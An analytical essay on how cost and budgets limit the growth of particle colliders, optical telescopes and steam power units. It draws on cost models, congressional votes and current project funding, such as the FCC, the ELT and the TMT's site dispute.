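By the time of the LHC, accelerators had become a clear case of budget-driven growth. It is harder to say how cost rises with energy when the technology stays the same. Panofsky thought the cost of a proton collider rises in proportion to its energy. *Muon-Muon and other High Energy Colliders* reports that accelerator costs rose as tunnel length to the power of 0.85, while the energy of proton colliders rose as length to the power of 1.3. Together these imply a cost-capacity exponent of about 0.65, although that figure partly reflects stronger magnets in newer machines.

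Shiltsev's cost model uses an exponent of 0.5. It divides the total cost of an accelerator built on an empty site into civil construction, accelerating equipment and power supply:

cost = α√(L / 10 km) + β√(E / 1 TeV) + γ√(P / 100 MW)

L is the total tunnel length, E is the collision energy and P is the site's electric power use. In billions of 2014 dollars, α and γ are both 2. β is 1 for ordinary magnets, 2 for superconducting magnets, 8 for ordinary radio-frequency cavities (the chambers whose electric fields accelerate the beam) and 10 for superconducting cavities.

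Shiltsev applied the model to a proposed 100 TeV proton collider with superconducting magnets, 100 km of tunnel and a power demand of 400 MW:

2√10 + 2√100 + 2√4 = 6.3 + 20 + 4 = $30.3 billion

The stated error is about 30% either way, so the true cost could be between $21 billion and $39 billion. Even that range may be too narrow. A version of the model in Shiltsev's *High-energy Particle Colliders*, fitted to 15 machines instead of 17, uses a β of 3 for superconducting magnets, which raises the estimate to $40 billion. The square roots are also partly a simplification. When Shiltsev fitted the cost of power supply separately, it rose in direct proportion to power, with an exponent of 1.0 ± 0.2. The model is still useful for checking proposals, since most people who propose a collider have reasons to hope it will be cheap.

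Shiltsev also estimated what the world could afford. Governments were spending about $3 billion a year on particle physics. If one machine received a third of that for a decade, it could cost about $10 billion, a third of the estimate for the 100 TeV collider.

### The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider

The SSC would have collided protons at 40 TeV, about three times the energy of the LHC, in an 87 km ring under Texas. Early descriptions put its cost at a little over $4 billion, according to *Looking Back* (1993), the American Institute of Physics' review of why the project failed. In 1989 a senior Department of Energy official said that the government would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all. By 1993 the estimate was just under $11 billion.

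Panofsky had warned in 1983 that a great leap in energy might not be affordable if the cost stayed near the $500 per MeV (a million electronvolts) of beam energy that the Tevatron's technology required. Some physicists were then speculating that a laboratory with a 20 TeV proton beam might cost $750 million, or about $40 per MeV, if they built it in the desert with cheap, weak magnets. The SSC, with two 20 TeV beams and stronger magnets, came to about $550 per MeV in 1993. That was $380 in 1983 money, about ten times the $40 estimate.

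Support in Congress fell as the estimates rose. The House of Representatives authorised the project by 309 votes to 109 in May 1990 (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 453*). An attempt to cancel it failed by 251 to 165 in 1991 (APS, *October 1993*). In 1992 the House voted 232 to 181 to kill it, but negotiators from the House and Senate restored the money (Time, *The 2 Billion Hole*). The House voted against it again in June 1993, by 280 to 150 (AIP, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993). The last vote, on 19 October, went against it by 282 to 143 (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). The project's share of the votes had fallen from 74% to 34% in a little over three years.

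This time the negotiators gave in. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that they redirected the year's $640 million in construction money to shutting the project down. President Clinton signed the bill at the end of the month, calling the loss serious for science. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports that the government had spent about $2 billion on the machine, which was one-fifth complete.

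Besides cost, AIP's review lists pressure to cut the budget deficit, poor accounting and the lack of significant foreign money as reasons for the cancellation. Of the 113 newly elected members who voted in October, 81 voted against the collider. Few opponents attacked the physics. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the campaign against the collider, called it good science that was not affordable. Congress kept paying for the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places. The SSC's cancellation is therefore evidence of what Congress would pay for this machine in a bad year, not of the most a rich country could pay for one.

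### The Large Hadron Collider and the gap since

CERN approved the LHC 14 months after the United States cancelled its own collider. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) reports that some member states resisted the cost, and that CERN reduced its permanent staff by roughly 800 during construction to absorb it. The United States contributed about half a billion dollars. Canelli argues that the two projects were the same kind of bet and that the difference was Europe's willingness to finish.

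Willingness surely mattered, but the LHC also cost less than half as much as the SSC would have, according to Shiltsev's comparison, and many countries shared the bill. CERN already had a 27 km tunnel, dug for an earlier electron collider called LEP, and accelerators that could feed the new ring. Panofsky had predicted in 1983 that a ring of superconducting magnets would eventually go into the LEP tunnel. He doubted that anyone would build a larger one, and so far nobody has.

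The SSC was one of several cancelled projects. *Ultimate Colliders* also mentions ISABELLE, a 0.4 TeV proton collider whose construction in New York State stopped in 1983, and UNK, a 6 TeV machine that Russia abandoned in the early 1990s. The number of colliders in operation fell from nine in the early 1990s to five in the early 2010s.

Physicists turned instead to improving luminosity, a measure of how many collisions a machine can produce. It has risen by more than six orders of magnitude since the 1960s. Japan's SuperKEKB has the same ring length as its predecessor, KEKB, and a similar collision energy, but its designers aimed for nearly 30 times the luminosity. By 2023 it had reached a little over twice KEKB's luminosity. CERN is also upgrading the LHC to produce more collisions. A Livingston plot doesn't show luminosity, so it makes the field look more stagnant than it is.

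### The next collider, as of late 2026

The Future Circular Collider (FCC), a proposed successor to the LHC, would be a 91 km ring under France and Switzerland. CERN (2026) announced in May that its Council had adopted a strategy with the FCC's electron-positron version as the preferred option. The Council has not approved construction and aims to decide by 2028, after national governments have considered the project and France and Switzerland have held public consultations.

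The collider would cost about €16 billion according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), or $19 billion according to Feresin's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026). In 2014 Shiltsev's model gave $10.4 billion, plus or minus $3 billion, for an early version with an 80 km tunnel. That is roughly $15 billion in today's money, with an upper limit of about $19 billion. The current estimate is therefore at the top of the model's range, and it may omit costs that the model includes. Shiltsev notes that European estimates often leave out research, contingency and overheads, and that American-style totals can be 2 to 2.5 times as high.

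Most of the money for the FCC has yet to be found. Fountas (2026), the Council's president, wrote in *Regrouping for success* that the European Commission's draft budget includes €3 billion for the project and that private donors have pledged €860 million. Together these would cover about a quarter of the cost. CERN is asking its members and other countries for extra contributions. The strategy recommends a reduced version if the full machine proves unaffordable. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has expressed doubts about the financing. If the Council approves the project in 2028, the collider could start operating in the late 2040s, several years after the LHC is due to close in 2041.

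Even then, the FCC would at first collide electrons and positrons, so it would not extend the energy record for proton collisions. Shiltsev lists it at 240 GeV, less than a fiftieth of the LHC's energy. It would study the Higgs boson, discovered at the LHC in 2012, much more precisely. A proton collider of about 100 TeV could later use the same tunnel. Even if that machine opened as early as 2060, collision energy would have doubled only about every 18 years since 2009.

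China has proposed a similar ring, the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC). Scientific American gave its cost as $5 billion, about a quarter of the FCC's. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences left it out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. Taipei Times (2025) quoted Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, as saying that the academy had chosen a smaller, lower-energy collider instead. Slides from IHEP (2026), the Beijing institute behind the CEPC, include a letter saying that the goal of finishing it before 2040 is no longer achievable. According to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025), the institute will apply again in 2030 unless Europe has approved the FCC by then. If Europe has, the institute will drop the CEPC and seek to join the FCC, so China and Europe may end up sharing the cost of one collider.

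### Whether money or physics sets the limit

In a ring, the energy of a particle depends on the strength of the magnets and the radius of the bend:

energy (TeV) = 0.3 × magnetic field (tesla) × bending radius (km)

The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and its bends have a radius of 2.8 km, which gives 7 TeV per beam. A 100 TeV collider needs 50 TeV per beam. With the same magnets, its ring would have to be about 190 km around. To fit into the FCC's 91 km tunnel, it would need magnets of about 17 tesla, twice as strong as the LHC's. A longer tunnel would allow weaker magnets. American physicists once designed a 40 TeV collider with 233 km of tunnel, and Shiltsev's estimate for it, $10–18 billion, is lower than his estimate for the SSC. Magnet strength therefore determines how much tunnel a given energy requires, but doesn't set a fixed maximum energy.

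Electrons face a stricter limit. Charged particles lose energy as radiation whenever their path bends, and in a ring of a given size this loss rises with the fourth power of their energy. Panofsky expressed the cost of an electron ring as one part that grows with the radius r and another that pays for replacing the lost energy:

cost = A × r + B × E⁴ / r

A smaller ring loses more energy to radiation, while a larger one needs more tunnel and magnets. The total cost is lowest when the cost of the lost energy equals the cost of the tunnel and magnets. This happens at r = E² × √(B/A), where the total is 2√(AB) × E². Doubling the energy therefore quadruples the cost, even at the cheapest radius. Protons are nearly 2,000 times heavier than electrons, so they radiate far less. In the same CERN tunnel, LEP reached 209 GeV with electrons and positrons, while the LHC has reached 13,600 GeV with protons.

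Straight colliders avoid this loss, but a particle passes through the accelerating equipment only once. According to *Ultimate Colliders*, a 1 TeV beam needs about 30 km of superconducting cavities, or 10 km of ordinary ones that produce a stronger field. Panofsky noted that above about half a TeV per particle, the two beams also make each other radiate as they meet.

Electric power is also a constraint. The chance that two particles produce a particular rare event often falls with the square of the energy, so the luminosity has to rise with the square to compensate. Panofsky calculated that the beam power of a straight collider would then also have to rise with the square of the energy, even though more energetic beams are easier to focus. He suggested that even a single world laboratory could use at most a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. CLIC, a 3 TeV electron collider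 that CERN has studied, would need nearly 600 MW.

For proton colliders, money has clearly been the first limit. In 1993 physicists knew how to build a 40 TeV machine and had begun building one. For electron rings, it is less useful to separate physical limits from financial ones, because radiation makes each step so expensive that no one is likely to pay for many more. A shortage of people could also slow construction. Shiltsev counted at most 1,500 accelerator physicists and experienced engineers in the world and cited a rule of thumb that one expert can sensibly spend $1 million a year. By that rule, a $10 billion project would occupy all of them for nearly seven years.

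### Muons and plasma

Some physicists expect a new technology to restart the curve, as earlier ones did. One candidate is a collider for muons, which resemble electrons but are 207 times heavier. At the same energy and radius, they radiate nearly two billion times less, so a ring becomes practical again. Because a proton's energy is shared among the smaller particles inside it and a muon has no internal parts, a muon collider can match a proton machine of much higher energy. *Ultimate Colliders* includes a proposal for a 14 TeV muon collider only 14 km around. Shiltsev's cost model gives about $13 billion for a 6 TeV version, or $2.2 billion per TeV, compared with $7.8 billion per TeV for CLIC. But muons decay within microseconds unless they are moving very fast, and nobody has built a collider for them.

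The other candidate accelerates particles with waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Experiments have produced fields of 30 to 100 billion volts per metre over distances of a few centimetres to a metre. These fields are about a thousand times stronger than those in superconducting cavities, and a 10 TeV collider that used them might fit within 10 km.

A shorter machine is not necessarily cheaper. Shiltsev asked what technology could deliver 100 TeV for $10 billion, using 10 km of tunnel and 100 MW of power. The tunnel and the power supply would each cost $2 billion, leaving $6 billion for the accelerating equipment. The equipment's cost in billions of dollars is β times the square root of the energy in TeV, so β must be 0.6. In 2014, plasma and other advanced methods cost at least 30 to 100 times too much to meet that target. For one 10 TeV plasma design, the tunnels, power supply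 and conventional accelerator that drives the plasma would cost about $9 billion, excluding the plasma sections.

Past hopes for a restart have been too optimistic. In 1999 King set out a plausible schedule in which five colliders after the LHC, three of them for muons, would maintain the historical pace into the early 2040s. None of the five is under construction. Panofsky discussed plasma acceleration in 1983 and explained why such methods might be slow to arrive. Governments are unlikely to spend billions on a machine supported only by theory and table-top experiments, so someone must first pay for large prototypes. Earlier prototypes were usually useful for research themselves, but the next ones may not be, and they would have to compete with the FCC for the same money.

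## Optical telescopes: four centuries of growing mirrors

Telescopes have grown much more slowly than accelerators. Astronomers measure a telescope by its aperture, the diameter of the lens or mirror that collects the light. A telescope with twice the aperture collects four times as much light and can show details half as wide. *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture* (Racine 2003) lists the apertures and opening dates of 177 optical telescopes, including nine that were then only planned. The largest telescopes have doubled in aperture about every 50 years since Galileo, and their collecting area has grown about a millionfold in 400 years. Accelerator energies grew by a similar factor in about 60 years.

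### From long tubes to large mirrors

The first telescopes were refractors, which focus light with a lens. A simple lens bends each colour by a different amount, so the image has coloured fringes. Seventeenth-century makers reduced the fringes by using weak lenses in very long tubes, typically 150 times as long as the lens was wide. Apertures doubled every 25 years, and at that rate would have reached 100 m by 1900. But the tubes became unmanageable, and astronomers gradually stopped using them.

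The achromatic lens, which John Dollond described in 1758, cancels most of the colour error by combining two kinds of glass. The first were only about a quarter as wide as the largest simple lenses, but they gave better images and were easier to use. Their record size then doubled every 45 years until 1897, when the Yerkes Observatory in Wisconsin opened a refractor with a 1.02 m lens. Anything larger would have needed a longer tube, and glassmakers could not make good enough glass at that size. Visitors to the Paris Exhibition of 1900 could look at the Moon through a 1.2 m lens, but astronomers got little use out of it.

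Record telescopes since then have been reflectors, which use a curved mirror. For the largest successful reflectors of the last 300 years, Racine found that aperture D followed an exponential curve closely:

D = 2.3 m × 2^((year − 1900) / 48)

The table compares this formula with three record telescopes and the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), which the European Southern Observatory (ESO) is building in Chile.

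| Telescope | Year | Aperture | Aperture from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker, California | 1917 | 2.5 m | 2.9 m |
| Hale, California | 1948 | 5.1 m | 4.6 m |
| Keck I, Hawaii | 1993 | 10 m | 8.8 m |
| ELT, Chile | 2030 (planned) | 39 m | 15 m |

The formula does not reach 39 m until about 2096, so the ELT is about 65 years ahead of the trend. That figure slightly overstates its lead, because Racine measured a mirror made of many pieces by the diameter of a single round mirror with the same area. The ELT will have 978 m² of mirror, according to ESO's *Facts about the ELT*. That area is equivalent to a diameter of about 35 m, which puts the ELT 60 years ahead.

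The size of the lead also depends on the period used to fit the trend. In *Giant Optical Devices*, Nelson and Mast used a growth rate that implies a doubling every 31 years, which matches the record telescopes of the twentieth century. Their curve reaches 39 m in about 2054. Growth has sped up by either measure, since the step from Keck to the ELT implies a doubling time of about 20 years.

### Racine's explanation

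The doubling time changed little through several changes of technology. Racine thought this was because technology alone had limited record telescopes. Those who wanted to build the world's biggest telescope had always found enough money, whether they were individuals in the 1700s, small teams in the 1800s or large institutions in the 1900s. Money did limit the next tier of large telescopes, which also doubled in size about every 47 years until the Second World War. Their growth then accelerated as universities and countries began to share costs, and by 2000 their doubling time may have fallen to 20 years. Racine calculated that the two curves would meet in about 2010, and left open what would limit growth after that.

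William Herschel's career supports the claim about technology. In 1782 he tried to cast a 0.6 m metal mirror, and the furnace exploded. His 0.45 m telescope of 1785 was almost exactly the size that Racine's formula gives for that year, and he used it heavily. His next telescope, with a 1.2 m mirror, was cumbersome and gave worse images, and he admitted that the smaller one was better for science. Disappointing large telescopes like this were fairly common before 1850, and they typically had twice the aperture of the telescopes that produced most of the results.

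Herschel finished the 1.2 m telescope in 1789, and Racine's formula reaches that size in about 1855, so the telescope was as far ahead of the formula as the ELT is now. Such a lead is less worrying for the ELT, because the Keck telescopes have used its basic mirror design for more than 30 years, whereas nobody had made a good metal mirror close to 1.2 m before Herschel tried.

Other evidence suggests that money mattered for record telescopes too. Nelson and Mast describe engineers at Kitt Peak National Observatory in Arizona who designed several 25 m telescopes in the late 1970s. The engineers concluded that they could build them, but astronomers could not afford one and gave the project little support. Most of the designs used segmented mirrors, which nobody had yet tested at that scale, so the engineers may have been overconfident. Racine's curve also leaves out telescopes that worked badly,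 which makes the upper limit look sharper than it was.

Racine attributed the faster growth of accelerators to people and money. Particle physics papers had 10 to 20 times as many authors as astronomy papers, a sign that physicists were pooling their resources on a much larger scale. But accelerators may also have been easier to enlarge, because for most of the telescope's history, its makers had to shape a single surface very precisely over a larger and larger area.

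### Why larger telescopes cost more per square metre

The construction cost of telescopes built before 1980 rose roughly as D^2.8, where D is the aperture diameter. For telescopes with one-piece mirrors built between 1980 and the early 2000s, it rose as about D^2.5. If capacity is measured by collecting area, which grows as D², the cost-capacity exponents are half of these, 1.4 and 1.25. Both are above 1, so cost grows faster than area. With the later exponent, doubling the aperture multiplies the area by 4 and the cost by 5.7, so each square metre costs 41% more.

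The mirror's area grows only as the square of its diameter (D²), but the volume of the dome grows as D³. The weight of the steel structure behind the mirror also tends towards D³, because it has to hold the mirror's shape at every angle. Nelson and Mast calculated that if a structure is simply enlarged, its sag under its own weight grows with the square of its size. Better designs can avoid much of the extra weight. The Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia is 100 m wide and weighs 8,000 tons, whereas a Keck telescope enlarged to that width would weigh 250,000 tons. However, a radio dish can have a far less accurate surface, because radio waves are much longer than light waves.

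Astronomers still have a good reason to prefer one large mirror to several small ones. Atmospheric turbulence blurs starlight, but adaptive optics, a system of mirrors that change shape many times a second, can remove much of the blur. With perfect correction, doubling the mirror's diameter collects four times as much light from a faint star and concentrates it into a quarter of the area on the sky, so the amount of background light mixed with the star's stays the same. The telescope can then make an equally clear measurement in one-sixteenth of the time, because the exposure needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the diameter.

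Cost grows as this speed to the power 2.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.6, the same exponent as in the chemical engineers' rule for tanks and pipes. So a larger telescope is poor value for collecting light but very good value for studying faint, point-like objects. Real systems, however, fall well short of perfect correction. In the simplest designs, the computing needed for adaptive optics also grows as D⁴, so a 39 m telescope needs about 230 times as much as a 10 m one. That would once have been a severe obstacle, but computing has become cheaper much faster than telescopes have grown.

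These exponents also show that limited budgets could explain why Racine's curve rose so slowly. With an exponent of 2.5 and no improvement in technology, doubling the aperture every 48 years requires the budget for the record telescope to rise by 3.7% a year after inflation. A budget that grew in line with an economy growing 3% a year would almost keep up. Accelerator builders needed much faster budget growth or much better technology, and for several decades they had the better technology.

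### Segmented mirrors and the price of 30 metres

Telescope technology has also improved, mainly by lowering the cost of telescopes of every size. After 1980, domes could be smaller because computers made it practical to use compact mounts that turn horizontally and vertically, and more strongly curved mirrors allowed shorter tubes. Then the Keck telescopes replaced the one-piece mirror, which is very hard to cast and support above about 8 m in diameter, with hexagonal segments that a computer keeps aligned.

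Each of these changes cut the cost of a given aperture by a factor of roughly two to three. In the early 2000s there were too few segmented telescopes to show whether their costs also rose more slowly with size. If costs still rise just as steeply with size, each new technology brings only a one-time saving. A 2.5-fold cut lets the same budget buy a mirror 44% wider, so doubling the aperture without spending more takes almost two such cuts.

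Extending the cost line for segmented telescopes gives about $1.4 billion for a 30 m telescope and $26 billion for a 100 m one, in 2000 dollars and without instruments. We can now compare these figures with cost estimates for the ELT, the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) planned for Hawaii, and the Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT) in Chile, which combines seven round mirrors into an aperture of 25.4 m. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) convened an outside panel, whose *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024) put the GMT at $2.6 billion and the TMT at $3.9 billion. Xavier Barcons, then ESO's director general, put the ELT at about €2.3 billion in *ESO Update and Expanding Horizons* (2025), including ESO's staff and the instruments that partner institutes contribute.

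| Telescope | Cost from the line (2000 dollars) | Project's estimate (converted to 2000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| GMT, 25.4 m | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| TMT, 30 m | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| ELT, 39 m | $2.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

The conversions are rough because the money is spread over many years and the project totals do not all include the same things. Still, the line was right to within about a factor of two. The 30 m telescope costs about 50% more than the line predicted, and the ELT costs roughly half as much as predicted. More optimistic estimates were much further off. Nelson and Mast, for example, once assumed that a 100 m telescope would cost $1 billion and calculated from the D^2.5 rule that a 25 m telescope would cost $30 million. The GMT's estimate is more than 40 times that, even after adjusting for inflation.

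On the same line, a 10 m segmented telescope costs about $95 million. The ELT will therefore cost about 15 times as much as a Keck telescope and have about 12 times the collecting area. Although the ELT has better optics, larger budgets explain essentially all of the growth in area since 1993, just as they explain the growth in collision energy from the Tevatron to the LHC.

### How Europe paid for the largest telescope

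As telescopes became more expensive, astronomers built fewer of the largest ones. Racine counted 19 telescopes of 6 to 10 m that opened, or were due to open, between 1992 and 2007. Only three projects are now trying to build anything much larger, and in 2025 Barcons described the ELT as the only one with secure funding.

ESO's 16 member states contribute according to their national incomes. Its regular income is €236 million a year (Barcons, 2026, *ESO*), so the ELT will cost almost ten years' income. When the members approve a new observatory, they also agree to pay for it, and ESO adjusts its budget each year for inflation, so it can plan decades ahead and spread the cost over the whole construction period.

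Even so, the ELT is late and over budget. In 2018 ESO expected first light, the telescope's first test observations, by the end of 2025, and in 2021 it moved the date to September 2027 (European Spaceflight, *Giant Dome Door Fitted to Europe’s Extremely Large Telescope*). ESO (2025) moved first light to March 2029 and the first scientific observations to December 2030, because of bad weather, slow technical development and equipment that failed during manufacturing. ESO's public fact sheet still gives a budget of €1.45 billion, but Barcons's slides from September 2025 give €1.6 billion, excluding staff support and contributed instruments. The higher figure may already include an increase of almost €90 million that Barcons announced in ESO's *Message from the Director General* (2025), warning that it would leave ESO's finances very tight for several years. These overruns are modest for such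 a project. The telescope is now more than 75% complete, according to ESO's *An update on the world’s biggest eye on the sky*.

### The $1.6 billion ceiling in the United States

American astronomers traditionally relied on private money, which paid for most of the Hale and Keck telescopes. The GMT has raised nearly $1 billion from private sources, the largest private investment ever in ground-based astronomy, according to McDonald Observatory's *Giant Magellan Telescope Advances to National Science Foundation Final Design Phase* (2025). That is well under half of what the telescope will cost. Both American projects therefore asked the federal government for the rest.

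The latest ten-year plan for American astronomy had recommended that NSF help to build both telescopes, ideally with $800 million each. On 27 February 2024 the National Science Board, which governs NSF, limited the total to $1.6 billion and asked NSF how it would choose between them. *NSF Likely to Drop One of Two Giant Telescopes From Consideration* (Ambrose, 2024) explained that the ceiling was not a promise to spend that much, and that Congress would have to approve any money.

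By the time NSF's panel met in July, each project said it needed the entire $1.6 billion. NSF's account for building major facilities had received an average of $187 million a year over the previous decade, so either telescope would take more than eight years of funding at that rate. The GMT would need over $200 million a year for at least five years, and the TMT for at least seven. The panel warned that without extra money from Congress, funding even one telescope would block or seriously delay almost every other large project, including a research ship for Antarctica and new detectors for gravitational waves and neutrinos.

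Just finishing the designs would cost $103 million for the GMT and $144 million for the TMT, from a budget that also pays for astronomers' research grants. NSF had requested only $79 million for those grants in 2025.

The panel found no technical risk that would stop either telescope from being completed, so by 2024 money was the main constraint on the GMT. Europe and the United States faced similar costs relative to their budgets, but ESO exists to build observatories, while NSF has to share its construction money among all the sciences.

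In its 2026 budget request, NSF said it could not afford two telescopes and advanced only the GMT to the final design stage, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *National Science Foundation budget plan drops support for Thirty Meter Telescope*. The same request would have cut NSF's funding by more than half. The GMT's formal approval came in June 2025 and covers only design, not construction. Cooper (2026), in *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*, reports that the project expects to finish the design by mid-2027. Full construction could begin in the 2028 financial year if NSF and Congress agree, with scientific observations in the 2030s.

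### Maunakea and the Spanish offer

The TMT also has no settled site. Its partners chose Maunakea, a mountain in Hawaii that many Native Hawaiians consider sacred, and protests stopped construction in 2019. NSF's panel treated access to the mountain and lack of money as separate risks, either of which could end the project. The panel praised the TMT's efforts to win local trust and noted that some former protesters now wanted the project to stay. But it judged the backup plan for losing Maunakea inadequate and pointed out that nobody could complete the final design without knowing the site.

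The GMT helps separate the site dispute from the funding problem, because it has an undisputed site in Chile and still lacks most of its construction money. A settled site would not have made the TMT affordable either. NSF had to choose between the two telescopes because of its budget, though the dispute probably influenced which one it chose.

Spain then tried to solve both problems. On 29 July 2026 its government offered to help build the TMT on La Palma, in the Canary Islands, which all the partners had already accepted as an alternative site. The government would provide €400 million directly and €600 million through the European Investment Bank (Wicho, 2026, *El consorcio que gestiona el Telescopio de Treinta Metros (TMT)*). On 18 September the TMT's executive director replied that the partners had not reached the consensus needed to accept the offer, according to the institute that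 runs the La Palma observatory (IAC, 2026).

The partners did not explain their decision clearly. The TMT project later called the offer innovative and solid and said the offer was not the reason for the refusal, according to RTVC's *El TMT desvincula de la propuesta española el rechazo a La Palma* (2026). Money may still have played a part. In 2024 the partners had committed $1.7 billion of the $3.9 billion cost. The Spanish offer was worth about $1.2 billion, so even if none of it had to be repaid, the project would have been about $1 billion short. *Descartan La Palma para el Telescopio de Treinta Metros* (Castañeda, 2026) reports that the partners still plan to build in Hawaii. An ESO brochure lists the telescope as "planned, no timeline".

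### Whether anyone will build a larger telescope

Scientific American's *Astronomy Is Facing an End of the Era of Monster Telescopes* suggests the ELT may be the largest optical telescope anyone ever builds, mainly because of cost and the difficulty of supporting something so big. ESO had considered a 100 m design, the Overwhelmingly Large Telescope, before it settled on 39 m for the ELT.

The cost figures support a weaker version of this claim. If cost grows as D^2.5, a telescope twice as wide as the ELT would cost about €13 billion, or 55 years of ESO's present income. No group of astronomers could pay for that. But two more changes of technology as useful as the last two would reduce the price to about €2 billion, slightly less than that of the ELT. Nelson and Mast noted that large telescopes take at least 15 years to build, so a successor is unlikely before the 2050s, but astronomers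 have been improving the technology for four centuries and may eventually build one.

Astronomers can instead get sharper images by combining the light from separate telescopes, a technique called interferometry. The detail they can see then depends on the distance between the telescopes, not the width of each mirror. ESO already does this with its four 8.2 m telescopes in Chile, and an upgraded instrument for this began operating in May 2026. However, the light collected is still limited by the mirrors' combined area, and the equipment has to match the lengths of the light paths to within nanometres. Nelson and Mast concluded that such arrays generally cost more than a single large mirror, are less sensitive and cover a smaller patch of sky. Interferometry can therefore replace a larger telescope for studying fine detail in bright objects, but not for finding the faintest galaxies.

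Space telescopes need no dome and do not sag under their own weight, so their cost might rise only as D². Even then, they would become cheaper than telescopes on the ground only at absurd sizes. The James Webb Space Telescope has a 6.5 m mirror and cost about $10 billion. The cost line for segmented telescopes gives about $33 million for a mirror that size on the ground, so Webb cost well over 100 times as much even after inflation. If the exponents are 2 in space and 2.5 on the ground, making both telescopes 100 times wider would narrow the gap only tenfold. Space telescopes are worth building for what they can observe from above the atmosphere, and governments were willing to pay Webb's price for that.

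ESO is now looking for its next major facility, which would operate in the 2040s. It has asked astronomers to start with scientific questions that existing and planned observatories cannot answer, and only then to propose a facility. Barcons complained in December 2025 that many astronomers were still thinking about the facility first.

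## Steam turbines and power plants: the end of growth in unit size in the 1970s

Power companies, unlike physicists and astronomers, can do the same work with several small machines as with one large one. For most of the twentieth century they bought larger and larger generators because these were cheaper per kilowatt. That growth ended in the United States in the early 1970s, and economists still disagree about whether the cause was the machines themselves or the market.

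In a steam power station, a boiler burns fuel and turns water into high-pressure steam. The steam expands through rows of blades on a shaft, turning the shaft, which drives a generator. A condenser then turns the steam back into water for the boiler. Engineers call the whole set a boiler-turbine-generator unit. Each unit can run independently, so a 1,000 MW plant may contain one 1,000 MW unit or ten 100 MW units.

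### Two routes to cheaper power

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) divides the cost of electricity into fuel, capital, and operation and maintenance. In simplified form:

cost per kWh = fuel price ÷ efficiency + (construction cost per kW × yearly capital charge) ÷ hours run per year + operation and maintenance

The capital charge is the share of the construction cost that the owner must recover each year, and it rises with interest rates. Hotter steam at higher pressure raises efficiency, which reduces the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour. Larger units cost less to build per kilowatt and need fewer staff per kilowatt. The two improvements also complemented each other, because expensive alloys and extra heating stages were easier to justify on a large unit. Roth (1971), in *An Econometric Approach to Technological Change and Returns to Scale*,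 examined American plants from 1948 to 1965 and found that new technology had not significantly improved their use of capital, fuel and labour, except by making larger plants possible.

J. W. Simpson, who ran Westinghouse's utility equipment business, explained the saving from size in Westinghouse Engineer (1966), using a transformer as an example. Doubling all its dimensions multiplies its weight by 8. Its electrical rating depends on the cross-section of the copper times the cross-section of the iron, and each quadruples, so the rating rises 16-fold. Weight therefore grows as the three-quarters power of the rating, so doubling the rating takes only 68% more material. Simpson thought this fairly typical of electrical equipment, though he warned that steam turbines were more complicated and that weight was an imperfect guide to cost.

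Westinghouse's turbine prices fit the rule very well. In 1950–52, half of the capacity that utilities bought came in units of 110 MW or more. By 1963–65, that threshold had risen to 480 MW. At mid-1960s prices, the earlier mix of turbines would have cost $26 per kilowatt, and the later mix cost $18. A 31% fall in cost per kilowatt for a 4.4-fold increase in size implies a cost-capacity exponent of 0.75. Simpson estimated that larger equipment had cut the total cost of buying and operating equipment by 25 to 35% in 15 years. He was a salesman as well as an engineer, but his estimate is believable given the price list.

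### From 5 MW to 1,300 MW

Charles Parsons built the first steam turbine generator in 1884. It converted 1.6% of the fuel's energy into electricity, according to Power Magazine. General Electric delivered the first 5 MW turbine to Chicago in 1903 (Harvey, 2017). In 1929 the State Line station, on the Illinois-Indiana border, opened a 208 MW unit that remained the world's largest until 1954, according to ASME's *State Line Generating Unit 1*. New York's main electricity company started a 1,000 MW unit in 1965, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, opened two 1,300 MW units at its Cumberland plant in 1973.

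| Period | Largest American unit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 to 1929 | 5 to 208 MW | 15% | 4.8 years |
| 1929 to 1954 | 208 MW | none | none |
| 1954 to 1965 | 208 to 1,000 MW | 15% | 4.9 years |
| 1965 to 1973 | 1,000 to 1,300 MW | 3% | 21 years |

By 1950, turbines had gone two decades without a new size record, but growth then resumed at almost exactly its old rate. The Depression and the war probably account for much of the pause, though a forecaster in 1950 could have concluded that turbines had reached their maximum size.

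The economist Robert Gordon argued in *Forward into the Past* (1992) that technology had also kept units small. New plants of 1947–50 had two units on average, and a few had three or four. He reasoned that their owners would have bought a single larger unit if it had been cheaper. This is suggestive, but owners may also have wanted several units so that the plant could keep running when one failed.

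The price of electricity did not closely follow the record for unit size. In Gordon's figures, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 7% a year from 1899 to 1948, including the years when the record stood still, but by only about 1% a year from 1948 to 1973, when the largest units grew more than sixfold. Much of the earlier fall must have come from other sources, such as rising efficiency. The average American plant converted about 3% of its fuel's energy into electricity in 1880 and 22% in 1947. After 1973, the price rose by about a third in ten years.

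By the three-quarters rule, a 1,300 MW unit costs about four times as much as a 208 MW one at the same prices. Larger spending per unit accounts for about 75% of the growth from State Line to Cumberland on a logarithmic scale. But demand was growing almost as fast. Output in the American utility sector, which also includes gas and sanitation, rose 5.7-fold between 1948 and 1973. The largest generator therefore took only a slightly larger share of the industry's resources than before, and similar growth could have continued for as long as demand kept up.

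### Hirsh's account of stagnation

The historian Richard Hirsh argued in a 1989 book, *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry*, that the technology itself stalled in the late 1960s, leaving utilities unable to offset the higher costs and stricter regulation of the 1970s. Their managers had done well with the same methods for decades, and most either failed to recognise the technical problem or did not want to believe it.

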